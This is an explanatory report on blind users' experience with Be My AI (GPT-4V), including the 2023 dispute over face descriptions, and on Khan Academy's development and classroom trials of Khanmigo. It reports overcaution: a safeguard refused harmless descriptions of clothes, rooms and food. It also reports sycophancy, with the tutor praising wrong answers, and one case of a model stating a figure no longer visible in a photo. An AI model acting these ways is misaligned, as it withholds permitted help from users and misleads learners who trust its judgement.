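Eight of those 14 users had trouble aiming the camera. Be My AI could tell them that a photo was blurred or cut off, but not how to take a better one. One woman was asked to get the label into the frame and didn't know how. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, sending more photos solved about two-thirds of the cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable, though bottles were especially difficult.

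Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how much photo quality affects image descriptions. They took 1,859 pictures of household products from a collection of photos taken by blind people. Of these, 729 were clear and 1,130 had flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, but sighted people could still identify the product. The researchers had four models describe each picture and checked the descriptions by hand.

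| Model | Clear photos | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

The percentages show how often each model identified the product correctly. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on clear photos but failed on about three in ten of the worst ones. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, an over-the-counter medicine, when the photo was blurred, turned sideways and missing half of the first letter.

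A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety, so "canned beans" without the type of bean was wrong. The failures therefore include true but incomplete answers, so the table does not give a hallucination rate. But a person choosing between two tins needs the missing detail. One respondent to the researchers' survey said that an app had identified canned pears as canned peaches. The reverse mistake could have been dangerous, because the respondent's husband is allergic to peaches.

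A smaller test of GPT-4V gave a more favorable result. In *Shifted Reality*, Agarwal and Mowar digitally altered photos taken by blind people, using no more than 16 photos for each type of change. They found no harmful effect from blur or darkness. Turning a photo upside down made the model mistake a Hulk toy for the Green Goblin, another comic-book character. When they cropped the calorie count out of a photo of a juice bottle, GPT-4V still gave the right number, without mentioning that it was no longer visible. The model had probably learned the number in training, so its answer would be wrong if the manufacturer changed the recipe. Garg and colleagues' result on blur is stronger because they used far more photos, with flaws from real use.

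The newest OpenAI model named in these studies is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The models available in late 2026 may well do better on the same photos. Testing them on flawed photos too would show whether they do.

### How users check the answers

Blind users have found ways to catch errors. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in September and October 2023, seven of whom used Be My AI. Many first tested an app on things they already knew. One took Be My AI to a familiar bar, where it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Another knew roughly how the buttons on a grill were arranged and could tell that the app had them in the wrong order. Others checked descriptions by feeling a package, shaking a tin, trying a second app or asking a sighted person.

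These checks take effort, and people don't always make them. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and partially sighted people who used AI to describe images, about three-quarters of whom used Be My AI. More than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Over 45% relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read medicine labels, a use Be My Eyes had warned against.

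Comparing several AI descriptions of the same image can make errors easier to catch. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), 15 blind and partially sighted people tried a system that showed how such descriptions differed. If one description gives a dose of 100 mg and another gives 200 mg, the user knows to check. Participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred the new system. Comparison elicits uncertainty that a single confident answer hides, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as taking a guide dog's harness for a purse.

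## What happened when blind testers asked GPT-4 to describe faces?

Besides reporting errors, Be My Eyes' testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of themselves, people they met, and people in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4V system card that a sighted person can get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. For part of 2023, the app gave blind users these descriptions too. Then it began hiding faces, and for roughly a week in September it refused to describe most photos with a person in them.

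### From description to refusal

Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, published one of the first demonstrations of the feature in spring 2023. The model described his studio, including a green toy frog on a shelf, and explained a diagram of speaker positions. Mosen also gave it holiday photos but didn't ask about anyone's face. The evidence that early testers could get descriptions of faces comes from a comment on AppleVis' May 2023 podcast episode, *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer*. A tester called Martin recalled there that both the episode and one of Mosen's videos had included detailed facial descriptions.

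The blurring had started by 6 July. That day Mike Buckley, chief executive of Be My Eyes, demonstrated the app at the convention of the US National Federation of the Blind and photographed its president. The app described a man in a suit and tie near a podium. Buckley (2024) says in *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* that the system had blurred the man's face. He asked how blind people could use such a tool for social media or family holiday cards, and said they would probably have to lobby regulators.

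The New York Times covered the story later that month in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Mosen told the newspaper that Be My Eyes had recently stopped giving him information about faces, citing privacy. He was disappointed and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. The restriction also affected Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had GPT-4's image input too. Some of its users got a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding faces.

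The rules changed at least twice more in September. Peggy Kern, a tester who left a voice message for Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully, had joined while faces were hidden. A few days before the message, the app suddenly began describing faces. Then it stopped describing any of Kern's photos with people in them and showed a warning about sensitive content. Kern took a selfie to check an outfit and got no description, even of the clothes.

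Other testers tried to work out the rule. On AppleVis, one said a friend in Canada could still get descriptions of some photos of people, so others tried changing their location settings or connecting through another country. One tester who did both saw no difference. Another couldn't get a description of a funnel cake, apparently because the photo also showed the person holding it.

David Redmond of Vision Ireland, a sight-loss charity, wrote that arguments in Facebook groups had reached boiling point and that some users blamed Be My Eyes. The company responded on 18 September in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), saying that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave them out for legitimate privacy reasons. It said that it shared users' frustration and was working with OpenAI on a long-term solution, but might not be able to fully enable facial description soon. The next morning,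 testers found the app describing faces again. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working.

### Describing, inferring and naming

Be My Eyes insisted in its statement that it was asking for descriptions of faces, not identification. OpenAI's policy also covered inferring traits such as age or race, which falls between describing a person and identifying them.

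| Ability | Example | What OpenAI measured | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing visible features | "What colour is her hair?" | No published score | Faces, for parts of the pilot |
| Inferring traits | "How old is he?" | Accuracy on age, race and gender | Most such requests |
| Identifying a person | "Who is this?" | Accuracy and refusals | Naming people, and judging whether two photos show the same person |

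OpenAI used public collections of face photos to test how accurately the model identified people's traits, and found that its accuracy was similar across groups. OpenAI still blocked most requests to identify traits, because people can use the answers in harmful ways even when the model is equally accurate for every group.

OpenAI treated "ungrounded inferences" separately. These are conclusions that neither the picture nor the prompt supports, such as an answer to "what job does she have?" or "who is more dangerous?" The red team had seen early versions produce stereotypes. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about her weight. OpenAI used examples from the red team to train the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, and after further training it refused 100% of them in OpenAI's tests.

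In practice, the categories overlap. During the September dispute, a tester posted a description on AppleVis that included "a woman with glasses and red hair, smiling". Another description was of a young boy with a cheerful expression. Both contain judgements about gender, and the second adds age and mood. It would be hard to describe a family photo usefully without any of these, yet OpenAI listed as an open question whether models should infer gender, race or emotions.

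### How good was GPT-4 at recognising people?

Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other employees. It was less thorough than Clearview AI and PimEyes, which are built to find faces on the internet. Agarwal said it might also misidentify people, such as by confusing one famous technology executive with another.

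OpenAI tested whether the model could identify people in photos, using celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. It reported that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of these requests and reduce the model's accuracy to 0%.

These two figures measure the safeguard and are weak evidence of the underlying ability. Suppose a model without safeguards can name 70 of 100 celebrities. OpenAI then trains it to refuse, and it declines 98 of the 100 questions. Its measured accuracy falls almost to zero, although it may still be able to tell the celebrities apart as well as before. In OpenAI's accuracy tests, the model had to choose from five answers. Random guessing would have scored about 20%, so a score of 0% means that the model was declining to answer.

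OpenAI also tested whether the model could pick out a person from other photos after seeing a reference picture, and whether it could name prominent people from a single image. It published the results as a chart in the appendix and did not discuss them in the main text.

The first of these tests is closer to what many blind users would need. By Agarwal's account, the model couldn't have named most of their relatives anyway, because they don't have Wikipedia pages. A user could instead supply a labelled photo of a sister and ask if she was in the wedding pictures, but OpenAI's policy ruled this out too.

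The refusal rate also covers only requests to identify someone. Redmond wrote that the app had once given him a person's name without his asking, and he concluded that it recognised faces. He didn't say whose name it was, and the model could have read it in the picture or picked it up from the conversation. For example, when he asked about "this young gentleman, David", it replied about "the young man named David". But if the model did name people from their faces without being asked, a test of direct requests would have missed it.

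### Privacy against equal access

The legal worry was about consent. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's agreement before using their biometric information, including faceprints (measurements that can identify a face). An app can get that agreement from its users through its terms, but not from a stranger in the background of a photo. OpenAI had reason to take the Illinois law seriously. According to Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?*, users alleged in the lawsuit P.M. v. OpenAI that the company had violated it.

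Mosen told his listeners that Illinois was the main obstacle and that the companies were considering a check that would withhold face descriptions only there. Andy Lane, an early tester, gave a similar account on AppleVis. Be My Eyes didn't mention such a plan in its statement, which referred only to a patchwork of national and international laws.

Testers, however, described what they had lost. One had been exchanging selfies with a boyfriend in Britain who was also blind. Another had got married that month and was nervous about being left out when everyone looked at the photos. The app had described a family gathering the day before the wedding, then blocked the wedding pictures. Once it worked again, he understood why someone had captioned one of the pictures "Wow!"

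A listener in Malaysia told Living Blindfully that the restriction was paternalistic, and that OpenAI could protect privacy by not keeping the images. Deleting them would reduce the danger of a stored collection of faces, but the model could still describe the person in the picture in a false or insulting way.

Redmond compared the problem to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where the passenger's rights override the driver's objection to the dog. He didn't think society had yet decided whether a blind person's right to a description should override a stranger's wish not to have their face analysed.

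One AppleVis commenter rejected the talk of rights and argued that the app had never described faces fully. The commenter said it would not describe, for instance, whether someone's ears were symmetrical or their chin pointed. Martin replied that it had answered such questions a little over a week earlier.

The testers had the stronger case on plain description. A blind person who learns that the man across the table has a grey beard knows no more than everyone else in the room. A description can also let the user identify someone. The newly married tester, who had lost his sight fairly recently, could work out who everyone was in the family photo from what the app told him. But he already knew these people, as a sighted guest would have.

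Naming strangers is different, because most sighted people can't do that either. An app that did it would give its users a new power over others, and limiting that power to blind people would be difficult. Mosen mentioned in his demonstration that some older apps named the occasional celebrity, but famous people have less to lose from being identified than passers-by do. Deccan Herald reported that Google let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition tool and that OpenAI was considering the same approach.

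### What OpenAI changed

On 25 September 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces and features without identifying them by name. It hoped "someday" to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do. By then, the app had already been describing faces again for six days. Neither company explained the fix, though Lane guessed at the time that Be My Eyes had been given a "bypass". *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI* (Lane, 2023) said that the legal issues around faces had been the most notable of the trial's "ups and downs".

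Be My Eyes opened the feature to a much wider group that same day. Its *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) suggested using the app to check make-up and to get descriptions of photos from special events, both of which would have been impossible ten days earlier.

OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users a stricter version, writing in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) that it had significantly limited the chatbot's ability to analyse people and make direct statements about them. It did learn from Be My Eyes that its users valued being able to discuss pictures that happened to include people, for example when someone appeared on the television while they were trying to set up the remote control. Blind users of Be My AI thus seem to have received special treatment, although OpenAI still listed whether they should as an open question.

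Description has since become a normal use of these products. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* covers people who ask AI about their own appearance. In it, Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, raises a newer worry, that blind people may now compare themselves with an AI's perfect version of themselves. They can't check in a mirror whether the AI's criticism is fair.

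European law has also become more specific since the AI Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists among the banned uses building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation. The ban on inferring emotions applies to workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It does not appear to cover telling a blind woman that her grandson is smiling in a holiday photo, but it might cover telling a blind teacher whether the class looks bored.

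It is less clear how far OpenAI has relaxed its own rule on naming people. The debate is now largely about smart glasses made by other companies. In July 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that Meta was exploring face recognition for its glasses, including as a tool for visually impaired people. A month later, Köver (2026) wrote in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* about growing calls in Germany to ban such glasses as tools for secret surveillance, and asked how blind people who benefit from them deal with the conflict.

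### Did the testers discover the ability?

GPT-4's ability to recognise famous people was probably not a surprise. The model learned from pictures and text on the internet, where photos of famous people usually come with their names. Agarwal told the New York Times that, for this reason, the model's image analysis was not "unexpected", and pointed out that software for recognising celebrities already existed.

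According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, OpenAI had also studied CLIP, an earlier model that links images with text, and found gender and age bias that suggested the model was unsuitable for facial recognition. Biometric Update dates this work to August 2022, but OpenAI's system card cites a 2021 paper on CLIP by Agarwal and others. Both dates are before Be My Eyes first tested GPT-4V.

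This is still indirect evidence. OpenAI left images out of its March 2023 system card and hasn't said when it ran its face tests, so a Be My Eyes employee could have been the first person to see GPT-4V name someone. Even then, OpenAI would have had good reason to expect the ability. By July the company knew roughly whom the model could recognise and was holding the ability back. Identification therefore belongs with the withheld abilities.

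Besides Be My Eyes, OpenAI learned what people would ask from more than a thousand other early users, who tried GPT-4V over three months. It analysed samples of their requests from July and August, partly to see how often they wanted to identify someone. A fifth of the sampled prompts were requests for general explanations or descriptions, including questions such as "who is this?"

The blind testers could report that the September safeguard, which blocked descriptions of faces, also blocked descriptions of clothes, rooms and a funnel cake. OpenAI's published tests measured how often the model refused requests it was supposed to refuse, but none measured how often it withheld a harmless description.

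## What did Khan Academy find about tutoring, and did it hold up in classrooms?

Blind users often couldn't tell when GPT-4 was wrong about a photo. Khan Academy was better placed to catch mistakes, because people had already written solutions to the exercises on its site. But in their first days with the model, Khan Academy's staff decided they didn't want GPT-4 to give students solutions.

### A plain instruction

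Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, began by asking GPT-4 all kinds of questions and having it write poems. She and Sal Khan then turned to tutoring. GPT-4 was good at answering questions, but students learn very little from a tutor who answers every question. They told OpenAI that they wanted the model to help students get to the answer themselves.

OpenAI's staff told DiCerbo to put the request for guidance into the prompt, advice she called "our first lesson in prompt engineering" on the podcast CRAFTED. She described the effect to the columnist Rick Hess in Education Week's *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (Hess, 2025). The instruction opened with "You are a Socratic tutor. I am a student." and asked for help in finding answers instead of the answers themselves. With this instruction added, the model responded differently to the same question and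 "started doing some of the things good tutors do".

So OpenAI taught Khan Academy about Socratic prompting. OpenAI's staff already knew in September 2022 about the ability behind the Socratic tutor that OpenAI advertised in its March 2023 launch post. Khan Academy supplied the reason to want such a tutor, but by the tests used here, the tutor was better elicitation of a known ability.

Staff soon had ideas for other uses. About two weeks after the first look, some 30 of them spent a hackathon trying the model on essay feedback, debates and conversations with literary characters. Shawn Jansepar, who led the engineering, recalls in *Scaling AI in Education* (2024) that Khan Academy made little headway that autumn until it settled on fewer uses in December.

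Three sentences of instructions were not enough for a product. Students who couldn't get an answer out of the tutor looked for one elsewhere in Khanmigo. For example, they opened the chat with historical figures and asked Pythagoras to explain his theorem. Khan Academy had to add restrictions there too.

Later research suggests that the difficulty isn't unique to GPT-4. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a 2026 test based on 462 transcripts of human tutoring, found that models told only to act as tutors tend to help too much and miss chances to push a student further. The models did substantially better when their prompts described what the graders were looking for, but they still varied considerably in how well they adapted their help to the situation.

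### Working that the student doesn't see

A Socratic tutor has to know whether the student's last step was right before it can choose a question. GPT-4 writes one word at a time, so if it replies at once, it may write "Well done" before doing any of the maths.

Khan Academy first added an instruction to think about the problem step by step, which DiCerbo said helped a little. It then introduced what she calls "AI thoughts", text the model writes for its own use before it replies. Jansepar described a version that splits the work into two requests to the model.

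Suppose that a student has to solve 10 − 4(x − 2) = 2 and enters x = 0. (The example is invented.)

1. Khanmigo's software sends the model the exercise, its worked solution and the student's answer.
2. The model works through the problem in text that the student never sees. It can multiply out the bracket to get 10 − 4x + 8 = 2, or it can subtract 10 from both sides and then divide by −4. Both routes lead to x = 4.
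3. The model also looks for a route to the student's answer. Someone who multiplies −4 by −2 and gets −8 will end up with 2 − 4x = 2, so x = 0. Someone who takes 4 from 10 before dealing with the bracket will get x = 7/3, so that probably wasn't the mistake.
4. The software sends these notes back to the model in a new request, which asks how to tutor the student. The student sees only the reply, perhaps "What do you get when you multiply −4 by −2?"

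Without the third step, the model could identify x = 0 as wrong but would have to guess where to start. Jansepar, one of Khanmigo's makers, chose a single real example to show his audience, in which a student had distributed a negative four incorrectly. ChatGPT praised the step as correct, while Khanmigo pointed to a mistake in the distribution and asked a guiding question.

The basic technique was already public. In January 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei described chain-of-thought prompting with a few worked examples. That May, a team led by Takeshi Kojima at the University of Tokyo got a similar effect without examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step". DiCerbo said that other people were finding the same thing. But those researchers wanted correct answers to set problems, whereas Khan Academy gave the model the correct answer and used the extra working to explain a wrong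 answer.

This is also better elicitation, though more original than the Socratic prompt. Jansepar reported a substantial improvement from separating the diagnosis from the reply. Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* (2024) described a significant improvement after staff told the model to write out all the ways a student might have reached an answer. Neither gave a number, so it is hard to say how much the method helped. The 2024 post listed that instruction among recent improvements, more than a year after GPT-4's release. DiCerbo did not date the first "AI thoughts", so Khan Academy may have worked out part of the method before the launch and part of it well after.

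### Bad sums and undeserved praise

AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* reports that early versions made mistakes as simple as 9 + 5 = 16. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo explains that this happens because a language model predicts which numbers are most likely to come next instead of calculating, and the most likely number isn't always the right one.

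Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a calculator written in Python. When the system detects a calculation in a conversation, it sends it to the calculator, and the model uses the result. This made students wait five or six seconds, so Khanmigo displayed "doing math" and bobbed its head while they waited. DiCerbo asked a child sitting next to her whether the wait was too long. The child said no, because she sometimes took a while to do math too.

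These mistakes added little to what was already known about the model from OpenAI's published maths scores. Khan Academy warned its supporters about them on launch day, and OpenAI's customer story *Khan Academy* described early pilot participants watching for and flagging errors.

Khanmigo also sometimes did the maths correctly but misjudged whether the student was right, a fault that a calculator can't fix. DiCerbo told CRAFTED that the model had a "positivity bias" and would write "great job" about a wrong answer. OpenAI had warned more generally that GPT-4 could accept obviously false statements from users. Accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful in a lesson because a student who has just been praised has no reason to look for the mistake.

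Khan Academy got better results from the model by giving it material that people had written. Staff reviewed a large set of conversations by hand and found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had the exercise's steps, hints and solution before it judged anything. Khanmigo also had trouble with graphs and number lines, so staff wrote text descriptions of all the graphics for it.

Writing the instructions, or prompts, raised two other problems. The first was that GPT-4 gave a different answer each time, even to an identical prompt. Such models normally do this because they choose each word partly at random, but it surprised people used to ordinary software. If a tutor gives away the answer one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while twenty tests have a 12% chance. Khan Academy's engineers built a "prompt playground", where staff could run a prompt 10 or 20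 times and compare the replies. The second problem was that changing a single sentence could alter the model's whole behaviour, so they also needed a library to keep track of the versions of each prompt.

The model also began to ignore parts of the instructions at random when prompts got too long. Khan Academy ran into this when it used one prompt to assess a whole essay, so it replaced that prompt with five, one each for the introduction, evidence, structure, conclusion and style. OpenAI had already conceded that GPT-4 didn't always follow its system message, and Khan Academy learned that long prompts were one cause. DiCerbo did not say how long a prompt had to be for this to happen, or how often it did.

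None of these findings includes a rate. Jansepar admitted that testing was uneven in the early years. Maths tutoring had substantial test coverage, while some activities, such as talking to a historical figure, might have no tests. For those, someone who knew the activity would try it by hand whenever the model changed.

### A test for marking students' work

In 2024 Miller and DiCerbo published CoMTA (Conversation-Based Math Tutoring Accuracy), a set of tutoring conversations. It tests whether a model gets the maths right while tutoring, including whether it recognises a student's wrong answer, which the maths benchmarks OpenAI had used did not test.

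*Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) reports that the set contains 188 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, which was running on GPT-4, on topics from elementary maths to calculus. Another set, MathDial, has 2,848 conversations, but GPT-3.5 played the students.

DiCerbo wrote that, on CoMTA, Khanmigo was much better at catching mistakes than GPT-4o without Khan Academy's additions, but she published no scores. The comparison also favoured Khanmigo, because CoMTA's conversations came from Khanmigo and staff used them to find and fix its most common errors.

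*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2025) gives the most detailed scores. It tested five models on the set and measured each one's accuracy separately on correct and incorrect student answers.

| Model | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.8% | 89.7% | 80.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 83.0% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
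| ChatGPT-4o | 79.6% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 87.7% | 66.3% |

Every model was worse at recognising wrong answers than right ones, the pattern DiCerbo had described. GPT-4o missed a third of the wrong answers. The overall scores make the models look better than they were, because a tutor that marked every answer correct would have scored about 56%, the share of students' answers that were correct, judging from the figures.

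The set is small, though. If it has about 80 wrong answers, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 66.3% is around ten percentage points either way, so the gap between GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o could be due to chance. Google also had an interest in the ranking it published.

CoMTA is now mainly of historical interest. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic grader to score four newer models' replies to conversations from another dataset. By the grader's scores, the models identified the student's mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases, located it in 72.5% to 78%, and gave the student something to do next in 46.5% to 63.5%. On Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), which tests how well models mark handwritten maths, the best model scored 91.3% in November 2026.

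Jansepar said in 2024 that the automatic graders Khan Academy was trying out caught about 70% of the maths mistakes its staff had labelled, so a dashboard that relied on them would have made Khanmigo look more accurate than it was.

### What Khan Academy's own experiments found

By 2026 Khan Academy was measuring what students did after a conversation as well as what Khanmigo wrote. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it ran about 20 experiments on more than 15 million tutoring conversations, comparing each new version with the existing one. Its main measure of learning was whether a student who had just received help solved the next problem on the same skill without help.

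Khanmigo already had access to the exercise on the screen. When it also received a summary of each student's recent right and wrong answers, the share of students who got the next problem right rose by 3.4%. Pointing out an earlier skill that the student hadn't mastered, and offering a quick review of it, added 2.7%. Giving Khanmigo examples of different types of problem had no effect.

Khan Academy also gave the model the full record of the session in JSON, a format meant for computers, but this made no measurable difference. Staff then converted the record to plain text and extended it to cover all the student's conversations about the same skill over the previous 24 hours. An automatic measure of how actively students were thinking rose by 5.09%. Because staff made both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered.

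By this time, Khanmigo had a separate "math agent" checking the maths in the background. When staff limited the agent to the steps the student had already taken, instead of having it solve the rest of the problem, Khanmigo gave away the answer half as often and replied 0.4 seconds sooner, while accuracy held steady. A full solution in the hidden notes helps the model judge a student's work, but some of it apparently leaks into the replies.

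The experiments used far more data than anything Khan Academy published in the early years, and the organisation reported failures along with successes. Its headline gain of six percentage points may be overstated. It seems to be the sum of the 3.4 and the 2.7, which came from separate tests, and the two changes may partly help the same students. Khan Academy adopted a change if it was more than 95% likely to be an improvement. With 20 tests, about one useless change would be expected to pass. A student who gets the next problem right may also have forgotten the method a week later.

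### The trial in Tennessee

Schools adopted Khanmigo quickly. The number of students and teachers using it in Khan Academy's partner districts went from about 68,000 in the 2023–24 school year to more than 700,000 in the next. In a TED talk excerpted on CRAFTED, Khan had raised very high hopes for personal tutoring. He said that it could improve results by two standard deviations, enough to turn an average student into an exceptional one. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.)

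*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, much lower than Khan's figure. The best evidence on what happened in classrooms comes from the randomised trial it reports, which Oreopoulos and Low ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Khan Academy took no part in designing or running the trial.

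The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available beside every exercise. The other year groups continued their usual remedial work without an AI tutor, though in 14 of the 18 schools at least some of them used other maths software. Both sets of students attended equally often, so any difference came from how they spent the sessions.

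The researchers compared scores on a standard maths test that the district gives every term. They reported these effects, in standard deviations:

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone assigned to the programme | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Estimate for students taking part | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The first-year effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The second-year effect was clearer, and students also practised more that year. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The licence cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars.

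The two rows differ because students left the remedial sessions when their maths improved. The researchers kept them in the comparison, since dropping the most successful students would have made the programme look worse than it was. They then estimated the effect on students who were taking part by dividing the average effect by the participation rate. That estimate is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

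The trial combined Khan Academy practice with Khanmigo, so it can't separate their effects. Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without AI. Students in the trial gained 0.0072 standard deviations for each hour of practice. In the earlier study the average was 0.0047, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. The gains in the trial looked like those from practice without AI. This comparison is weaker than the randomised part of the trial, however, because the margin of error on the 0.0072 runs from about zero to twice that figure, so it could miss a modest contribution from the tutor.

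For the second year, the researchers matched 563 students' messages to their work on more than 100,000 exercises. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
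| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Anything unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a question like "What is 6 times 8?" needs only a short reply, and those students may have been using Khanmigo as intended. The low-effort messages are easier to interpret, and DiCerbo had seen such messages in Khan Academy's own records. Her favourite was "Bro, IDK". In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrased, a student demanded the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong and the student saw no point in redoing it.

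Students who mastered more skills made more progress, but those who chatted more with Khanmigo made no extra progress once the researchers took mastered skills into account. This is only a correlation, and students who find the work hard may be the ones who ask for help.

By the time of the trial, Khan Academy had changed Khanmigo's models, calculator and prompts, so the trial also doesn't measure how well the GPT-4 it received in 2022 could tutor. The researchers had named Tennessee's state maths test in advance as an equally important measure, but those results were still not available in August 2026.

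### Khan Academy's reply

Khan welcomed the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he wrote that the number to remember was 0.14, the second-year estimate for students who took part. He thought the averages of 0.06 and 0.08 understated the result because they included students who had left the sessions, and because the other year groups had their own software.

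He was right about the comparison group, since a programme that does slightly better than other maths software may do much better than no software at all. He was less accurate about the 0.14. He wrote that the researchers had isolated the students who stayed in the programme all year, but they had deliberately avoided that and scaled up the average for everyone instead. Neither 0.08 nor 0.14 shows what the tutor did, because both figures describe the whole package.

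Khan did not dispute that students had rarely used Khanmigo, and had said so himself before. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* (Khan, 2026), he acknowledged that the first version had not changed learning as much as many people at Khan Academy had hoped. He maintained that for students who engaged with it, Khanmigo had worked as designed, probing their reasoning and behaving like a human tutor. But he gave no results for those students, who were probably more motivated than the rest to begin with.

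Barshay (2026) drew a harsher conclusion in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, written for the education news site the Hechinger Report. She wrote that the tutor "didn't add anything" and that students largely stopped using it when it refused to give answers. Both claims go further than the published figures support. Oreopoulos and Low could not rule out some benefit from the tutor, and among students still in the sessions, the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week through the second year. Khanmigo may have put students off in their first few days, but the figures don't show that.

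Khan told Barshay that he didn't regret releasing the tutor before knowing whether it worked, and was confident that it had done "no harm".

### Able to tutor, but seldom asked

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

Other experiments support the first part of that judgement. Oreopoulos and Low cite a Harvard study in which physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, on a test straight afterwards. They also cite a study in Ghana, where two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In both studies the lesson took place in the conversation with the tutor, so students couldn't ignore it and get on with the exercises.

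An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low describe, also supports Khan Academy's decision to withhold answers. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. So although students didn't enjoy the result, the instruction that OpenAI passed on in 2022 seems to have been good advice.

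Google's LearnLM Team found the same conflict when it asked teachers to act as students and try several models. "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", one wrote about ChatGPT-4o, before calling it no good as a tutor. The team suggested that Socratic questioning works partly through social pressure. It thought students make an effort because a teacher they respect is waiting for an answer, but don't feel embarrassed about keeping a chatbot waiting.

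Some students also don't know what to ask. DiCerbo described a science teacher who worked with her class to find useful ways to begin a question, then printed them on cards for the students' desks. DiCerbo, who had used index cards herself in the 1980s, was surprised to see students using them to learn how to talk to an AI.

Low use has also been reported outside Tennessee and with AI tutoring other than Khanmigo. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engaged with it. LA School Report described another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

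Khan Academy has since rebuilt Khanmigo to appear automatically after a wrong answer, so students no longer have to look for it. Its replies are minimal if a student asks for help before trying a problem. Khan also plans to count a second attempt made with Khanmigo's help towards completing an exercise, which would give the student who saw no point in trying again a reason to do so.

The Tennessee records give some grounds for doubt. On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. The researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The full redesign goes further by responding to a particular mistake, but it reached the schools only after the trial ended.

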